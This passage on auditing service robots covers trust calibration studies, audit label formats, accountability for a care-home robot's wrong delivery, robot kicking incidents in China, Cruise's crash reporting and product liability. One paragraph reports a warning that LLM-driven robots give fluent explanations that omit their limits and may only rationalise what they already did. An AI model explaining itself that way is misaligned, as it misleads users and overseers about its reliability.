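More trust is better only if it goes to the systems that deserve it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested this by measuring what people did. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers.

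Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw each system's accuracy rating. Every good system had a high rating, but so did a third of the bad ones, which scored well in tests but poorly on new cases. The larger the share of bad systems, the less likely it was that a highly rated system was good.

| Bad systems out of ten | Highly rated systems that were good | Expected accuracy of a highly rated system | Extra correct answers per ten with ratings |
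|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 0.3, possibly chance |

The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own, so participants should have delegated in the first two situations and answered for themselves in the last. But the ratings had no detectable effect on how often people delegated. Participants got more answers right because they chose better systems.

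Another 30 people also saw how well each system performed on new cases, so they could tell the one good system from the nine bad ones with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they would have earned more by delegating all of them.

This supports using audits to choose which robot to buy. It gives less support for using them to decide how far to rely on a robot, which is the decision a nurse in a care home faces, usually with only one robot available. The simulation is also quite artificial. Someone who did the opposite of what a bad system advised would have been right 85% of the time, and real robots are rarely wrong so consistently.

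### When the robot is in the room

People may also rely on a robot after seeing it perform badly. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people through a building, and it navigated badly for half of them. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled a corridor with artificial smoke, and all 26 people followed the robot. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

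Some participants may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in danger. Only 13 people had seen the robot fail, so the result is compatible with about a fifth of people refusing to follow such a robot. Even so, it seriously challenges the idea that users adjust their reliance to the evidence. People who had watched a robot get lost still followed it minutes later, so a report they read a month earlier may not stop them either.

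A robot's manners can also affect whether people heed it. In a preliminary study by Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, a robot interrupted people to warn them of a hazard. The 30 participants were solving Sudoku puzzles in a house in Hertfordshire, according to Menon's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*. They tended to act on the warning more often if the robot was socially credible than if it broke social norms. *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions* adds that they were more likely to accept the credible robot's assessment when it contradicted their own experience. The sample is small, and the researchers call the result only an indicative trend.

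A robot's mistakes don't reliably correct misplaced trust in it. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports an experiment with young men in which trust in an expressive robot fell when it made conversational errors, but the same pattern did not appear with a version that stayed still. Salem et al. (2015) describe earlier work where a humanoid's inappropriate gestures made people like it more, although they also made it less reliable and predictable. Liking a robot is different from trusting it, but it may affect whether a resident complains about the robot or checks what it brings.

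### Explanations and apologies

An explanation helps calibrate trust only if it is true and shows the user when to be careful. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, cite earlier studies that link robots' explanations to higher trust. But they warn that robots run by large pretrained models tend to give fluent, generic reasons that leave out the model's limits and may only rationalise what the robot has already done. They argue this point but do not test it in an experiment.

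Fernández-Becerra and colleagues call explanations essential to trust, but they did not test whether people relied on the robot more appropriately after reading its explanations. If the care-home robot says "I chose this cup because it has your name on it", Mrs Ellis may be reassured whether or not the robot read the label.

Apologies are a more direct attempt to win back trust. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, explained, promised to do better or denied responsibility. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denial worked worst.

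This is arguably a good result, since an apology doesn't make a robot more reliable. After the wrong-cup incident, an auditor could give the staff better reason to trust the robot again by repeating the failed delivery 200 times with planner 4.2 and publishing the results.

### A hospital robot in a private home

In a hypothetical case, an auditor watches a robot make 1,000 deliveries in a hospital and correctly finds that it brought the right item 997 times. A family reads the finding and buys the same model, with the same software, to bring an elderly father his medicines at home.

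In the hospital, the robot made one mistake with the 990 items that had electronic tags and two with the ten that had none. Nothing in the father's home has a tag, so the result that applies to him is two errors in ten deliveries. With so few deliveries, the true error rate could be anything from about 3% to 56%.

The family relied on a competent audit and still put the father in danger. The case resembles Erlei and colleagues' experiment, in which some systems had high accuracy ratings but worked poorly outside the test. Eide and Holt's rule that hospital evidence can't count towards a permit for a private home would prevent part of the problem.

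The hospital audit is still partly useful to the family. Measurements of how hard the gripper squeezes, for example, should still hold because the gripper is the same. The audit report should group its findings by the conditions they depend on, and describe those conditions in terms a buyer can check. "Tested almost entirely with tagged items" is much more useful to the family than "tested in a clinical environment".

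### People who never chose the robot

A visitor to the care home hasn't bought the robot, read the audit report or agreed to be near the robot. In *How do you trust a robot you've never met?*, Liphardt (2025) imagines a robot that approaches someone in the street, greets them by name and offers to carry their groceries. Liphardt, who runs a robot software company, proposes that robots should have public rules, verifiable track records and logs that people can audit.

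These might help an investigator, but a passer-by has only a few seconds to decide whether to step aside. They will probably assume somebody has checked the robot, since it is allowed to be there. This assumption is warranted only if the law requires such checks and someone removes robots that fail. Audits can protect bystanders without affecting their trust, because the care home or a regulator can act on the result for them.

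A mark on the robot could still be useful if it helped bystanders respond to what the robot does. A visible stop button, an identity number and a telephone number that someone answers would let them stop the robot and report what it did. A seal alone would not help them respond if the robot came too close.

### How to report the result

The main options differ in how much detail they give and how much effort they require from the reader.

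| Format | What a user can learn | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | The robot met some set of criteria | Mixed effects on trust | Users assume it covers everything |
| Graded label | Roughly how well the robot did | Trust follows the grade | One grade hides differences between tasks |
| Task-by-task sheet | Which tasks to give the robot | Only indirect | Users may ignore or misread it |
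| Public incident record | What has gone wrong in use | Only indirect | Counts mislead without exposure |

*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) is the most relevant study of graded labels. Its 102 participants rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants that carried a low, intermediate or high grade for data security and privacy, or no label. Trust rose with the grade, and participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate grade. If the same is true of robots, a maker with a poor result could gain trust by leaving the label off, so a voluntary scheme would work badly.

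Pfeuffer also found that people trusted products more with a text label than with a graphical label showing the same grades, and she recommends text for increasing trust. But the two labels gave the same information, so the extra trust wasn't due to any difference between the products. The better label is the one that leads people to rely on good products and avoid bad ones, and her study didn't measure that.

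A task-by-task sheet, such as the one Bharadhwaj proposed, would suit a care home best because it could cover drinks and laundry separately. No one seems to have tested how people use such a sheet for a robot. Erlei and colleagues' results suggest that fuller information helps, but that people still won't use it as well as they could. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, found in interviews that AI labels have to balance simplicity against detail. One compromise is to label the robot with its software version and three short lists: what it may do alone, what a person must check, and what nobody has tested. The full sheet could go to the manager.

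Studies outside AI offer evidence on public records. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and attracted customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards in health care also changed behaviour, but led some providers to select patients by risk. Robot makers could similarly steer their robots away from residents with swallowing disorders. That might be safer for those residents, but it would make the published record look better without improving the robot.

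An incident record also needs to state how many deliveries the robot made. Otherwise, readers may prefer a robot that brought the wrong cup twice in 1,000 deliveries to one that did so ten times in 100,000, even though the first robot's error rate is 20 times higher.

### When publishing faults lowers trust

Lower trust may be warranted when an audit finds faults, though makers may object that publishing them will put people off robots that could help them. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), researchers gave some people information that helped them recognise when an AI's stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. When the AI was overconfident, these people's average trust in its confidence scores was 4.18, which was more accurate than the 4.92 average among people without the information.

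But trust also fell when the AI was underconfident, even though it was more accurate than its confidence scores suggested. Participants in Tausch and colleagues' study reacted strongly to investment losses, which suggests that people can give a single bad outcome too much weight. Publishing a fault can therefore lower trust more than the fault justifies.

Suppose the care-home robot brings the wrong drink once in 1,000 deliveries and busy staff do so three times in 1,000. If the home publishes only the robot's errors, families may demand that it stop using the robot, and residents would then get three times as many wrong drinks. Tausch and colleagues suggest showing investors how other investments did over the same period. A care home could likewise publish its staff's error rate beside the robot's, but it would first have to start counting the staff's mistakes.

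## Whether audits make someone answerable

If the nurse had been out of the room and the drink had injured Mrs Ellis, her family would want somebody to explain what went wrong and put it right, not just report the robot's error rate. They could learn a lot about the delivery from an audit, but an audit can't always make anyone respond.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an inspectorate or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as bad publicity.

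A person can be accountable without having caused the harm. The care home's director may have to explain the incident to an inspector even though she was on holiday that day. The care worker who asked for the drink has causal responsibility, but her request was reasonable. Blame is the further judgment that someone acted badly without a good excuse. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept another legal penalty, and it doesn't always depend on blame. A robot maker may have to pay for an injury even if its engineers were careful.

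An audit supplies the information about conduct, the questions and the judgement in Bovens's accountability relationship. It doesn't create the obligation to take part, because a maker that volunteers for an audit can withdraw. It also rarely imposes consequences. Bovens observes that public audit offices can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually can't enforce them and leave that to parliament. For a robot, enforcement has to come from a contract, a regulator or a court.

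Publishing the robot's logs would not be enough either, since nobody in particular would have to examine them. If the auditor reports only to the maker, the maker is effectively its own forum, and Mrs Ellis's family can't ask anything.

### Who answers for the wrong cup

Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where outsiders can't tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. An LLM-driven robot involves several organisations, one of which may be an integrator, the company that installs the robot and connects it to the care home's systems. Each row of this table assumes a different cause for the same wrong delivery.

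| What the audit finds | Who has most to answer for | What they would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The rented model changed without notice and now misreads labels | Model supplier | Why it gave no warning |
| The maker sold the robot for care homes without a rule to read labels | Robot maker | Why it didn't foresee similar cups |
| The care-plan database was connected to the wrong room numbers | Integrator | How it tested the connection |
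| Staff put two residents' cups on one trolley, against the manual | Care home | Whether it had trained them |
| The nurse had the job of checking each cup, had time to do it and didn't | Nurse | Why she let the cup through |
| A remote operator had taken over and chose the left cup | Remote operator and employer | What the operator could see |

Most of these findings also raise questions for a second party. If the supplier changed the model, the maker still has to explain why its contract allowed the change and why it had no test to detect it.

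In the sample log, the system prompt had no rule about labels, and adding one cut the wrong choices from 190 in 200 to 3 in 200. This suggests that the maker is answerable. But if the contract left the system prompt to the integrator, the same evidence suggests that the integrator is answerable, so an auditor needs the contracts as well as the data.

Bovens describes several ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, which suits Mrs Ellis best because she doesn't have to find out which engineer forgot the rule. It can start with the person at the top and leave the organisation to discipline everyone else. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which is usually unfair. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, which is the fairest basis for punishment but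 needs the most evidence.

The care home has the reverse problem, which Bovens calls "many eyes". Families, care inspectors, its insurer and the data protection authority can all demand explanations, and they apply different criteria. The data protection authority may object to the same bedroom video that satisfies an accident investigator.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it or at least predict it. Nobody wrote the rules that a learning machine follows, and its makers can't predict what it will do in every situation. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, so on this view some harms have no responsible party.

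The argument depends on how exact the prediction has to be. The maker couldn't have known that its robot would pick up the left cup at 15:02, but it could easily have foreseen that a robot fetching drinks in a care home would sometimes mix them up, just as a dog's owner can foresee a bite without knowing whom the dog will bite. Testing makes such mistakes easier to foresee, and a maker whose own tests show the mistake can't claim it was unforeseeable.

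Other apparent gaps are only missing evidence, such as a log that omits the care plan, and a better record would close them.

Blaming anyone would be unfair if the maker tested the robot thoroughly, the rule about labels was in place, staff did everything right, and the robot still misread a label because of a reflection that nobody had thought of. Du and Chen's proof about recorded duties implies that such cases will occur.

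The maker can still be required to explain the failure, repair the robot and pay compensation, so someone can be accountable even when nobody is to blame. Victims often want a culprit as well as compensation, as a defender of Matthias might point out, but an auditor who names one when nobody was at fault adds another injustice.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argues that the human nearest an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its maker, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

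A 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, illustrates both her point and its limits. Prosecutors charged the safety operator but not the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had assessed risks poorly and supervised its operators badly.

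One reply to Elish is therefore that the nearest person sometimes deserves blame. An auditor can test this by asking whether that person could see the danger, had time to act and had the authority to stop the robot. In the sample log, the nurse presses the stop button 13 seconds after the robot lets go of the cup. She might have needed longer if she had been helping another resident to stand, and after hundreds of correct deliveries she would have had little reason to watch.

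Requirements for human oversight can make matters worse if they only give someone a way to stop the robot. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for mechanisms that let people suspend, adjust or take over a robot's operation. These mechanisms are useful in an emergency, but they also let others ask the person in charge of them afterwards why she didn't use them.

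### Two robots that kicked children

In June 2026 a humanoid robot in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang, in western China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identifies the robot as a Unitree G1. It reports that the boy was not seriously injured and that his mother criticised the staff for reacting slowly. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) reports that the show had no solid barrier and that many children stood close by. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists teleoperation among the systems allegedly involved.

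A worse accident had happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, but it became widely known only in August 2026. A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a visit with her kindergarten class. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). An employee of Hefei Anda, an exhibition company, was steering the robot by remote control. The museum said he had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly.

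聯合新聞網's *看機器人表演竟被一腳踢掉4顆牙！5歲女童吃流質食物逾半年* (2026) describes surveillance footage of children standing around the robot as it moves forward, lifts a leg and spins. We can tell from the footage that the robot kicked a child, but not which command the operator gave or whether he could still have stopped the kick once it had begun. A log of commands might show this, but the published accounts don't mention one.

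Nothing in these accounts suggests that a language model chose either kick. Since a person was steering the robot in Xiangyang, Matthias's argument hardly applies there, but Elish's does. According to the newspaper 羊城晚报's *湖北一5岁女童看表演被机器人踢掉4颗门牙* (2026), the museum said the robot was still in training and not giving a scheduled show. The operator didn't necessarily decide that a kindergarten class could stand next to a robot in training. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the girl's family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records and got none. It also quotes an amusement-park manager who says operators don't know what counts as compliant, because the industry has no common standard. Without a rule on distance or training, an auditor would have few criteria for judging the company, and the operator's mistake would be the easiest fault to find.

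The parties argued about money for nine months. The company offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs, and the family wanted 150,000. By 27 August, within days of the press coverage, they had settled on undisclosed terms, according to a later report in 羊城晚报. The company told reporters that the robot was Unitree's and that the company only provided operating services.

Bovens counts the media among the informal forums to which public bodies must answer. Here the press may have achieved more than any official body, though the timing doesn't prove it. After the publicity, the family got a settlement but no published finding about why the robot was so close to the children. The museum promised to review its risks, and its Unitree robots were still performing at the end of August.

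### Cruise and the video

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), kept a far better record of its accident. On 2 October 2023 another car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi's software then misclassified the accident as a side impact and made the car pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The car dragged her 20 feet (about six metres) and severely injured her.

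The next day Cruise briefed city, state and federal officials. It "played, or attempted to play", in the words of its own summary, a 45-second video with nine camera views that included the dragging. Transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by that morning. But some of those who had to explain the accident found out only while watching the video with the officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

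Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. One explanation from the later investigation, according to IoT World Today, is that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting media stories that blamed their car for the original collision.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out that investigation for Cruise, interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reviewing more than 200,000 documents. It criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to officials, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the briefings, which is weaker than finding that nobody meant to mislead them. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise hired a separate engineering firm, Exponent,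 to analyse the cause of the crash.

The consequences came mostly from public bodies. California's regulators suspended Cruise's permits, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Cruise (2024) offered the state's utilities commission a settlement in January, and the commission later approved a penalty of $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission doesn't strictly contradict Quinn Emanuel, whose statement about intent concerned the spoken briefings. Cruise's chief executive had resigned in November 2023, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service a year later, citing its cost and growing competition.

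The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry passengers in California without a driver.

This case is strong evidence that a good record is not enough. The video was accurate and unaltered, so a hash chain would not have helped. The problem was that Cruise decided how to present the record to the people who were supposed to judge it. A rule requiring the company to send the regulator the complete recording within a day, with a written account of every movement after the first impact, would have addressed that problem directly.

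The officials still needed the record, because without it they would have had much less to compare with Cruise's account. They could also suspend Cruise's permits. A care-home inspector who learned that a robot maker had left something out of its account might have no similar power.

### Audit evidence in European courts

In the EU, someone injured by a robot will often rely on the revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. The maker is liable for a defective product, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the needs of its intended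 users, such as people who can't safely swallow ordinary drinks.

The near miss would give Mrs Ellis no claim, because the directive compensates only for actual damage, such as an injury. If she had drunk, choked and been injured, she would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive would help her in several ways.

If the claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the maker to present evidence, such as a week of sensor data, in an understandable form. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses to disclose, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

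The court makes the same presumption if she shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction injured her. An audit could help her prove either. But the rule about reading labels is the care home's criterion and not a legal requirement, so breaking it would not trigger the presumption.

If the technology makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the court will presume it. The auditor's replay would greatly help her show that likelihood. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing that a staff member swapped the labels.

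The directive also simplifies the problem of many hands. If the rented model was defective too, its supplier may be liable alongside the maker, and Mrs Ellis can claim the full amount from either. A nurse's failure to step in doesn't reduce what the maker owes her. The maker also can't avoid liability by arguing that a later software update introduced the defect, if it controlled that update. As under machinery law, a care home that connected a different language model without the maker's consent might itself count as the manufacturer. Otherwise, claims against the home depend mainly on national negligence and contract law.

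An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation normally lasts ten years. But machinery law requires some of the robot's safety data to be kept for only one year, so a maker could lawfully delete much of the log before the person sues. An audit report from the week after the accident might then be the best evidence left.

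### American product liability

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and it generally requires a defect in the manufacture, design or warnings. In many states, someone who challenges a design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In the replay, adding one sentence to the system prompt prevented nearly all the errors, which would be unusually good evidence of a safer alternative. US law is less settled than EU law on whether software alone counts as a product, but a robot clearly does.

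American claimants can usually demand relevant documents before trial, including internal audits and near-miss reports. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve its records. If it loses electronic records, a federal court can impose the harshest sanctions, such as telling the jury to assume the records were unfavourable, only when the company meant to keep them from the other side.

Federal courts don't allow a later repair as proof of an earlier defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Mrs Ellis's lawyers therefore could not use planner 4.2 to prove an earlier defect.

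### Does liability discourage records?

Companies might hesitate to keep records that could help people prove claims against them. Suppose ten people a year each claim €100,000 from a maker whose robot was at fault in six of the cases. With complete logs, those six win and the maker pays €600,000. Without logs, perhaps only three can prove their case, and the maker pays €300,000.

No study appears to have measured how often robot makers act on this incentive. Makers also have reasons to keep logs, which help them defeat unfounded claims and find faults. Waymo publishes crash data even though people can sue it, but a company with good results has an obvious reason to publish them. The worry is greatest for records that rarely help a defendant, such as rejected plans and near misses.

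The EU directive only partly removes a maker's incentive not to record rejected plans. It penalises a maker for withholding evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but a maker that never recorded the plans has no record of them to withhold. The injured person might still benefit from the rule for claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving their case, but she would first have to show that a defect was likely.

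A stronger remedy is to require a minimum log by law and presume a defect whenever that log is missing. If the maker in the example could then rebut the presumption in only two of the ten claims, going without logs would cost it €800,000, or €200,000 more than keeping them. The law would have to list the required entries, since a duty to keep "appropriate" records would let the maker decide whether to log rejected plans.

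Another remedy is to keep some safety findings out of court. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents, and American law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages but allows its investigators' factual reports as evidence. Robot audits could be divided the same way, so that Mrs Ellis's lawyers get the log and the replay results but not the auditor's opinion about who should have written the rule. Protecting the whole audit would go too far, because a maker could then hide damaging facts by giving them to an auditor.

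Reports of near misses probably deserve the most protection, since near misses injure nobody and learning about them depends on people volunteering what they saw. In American aviation, pilots can report their unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names. A pilot who reports within ten days generally avoids a penalty, unless the event was a crime or an accident. A similar programme would give the nurse less reason to stay silent about the wrong cup. But nobody could use a report without names to hold the maker answerable for that particular delivery, so the care home would still need to keep the log.
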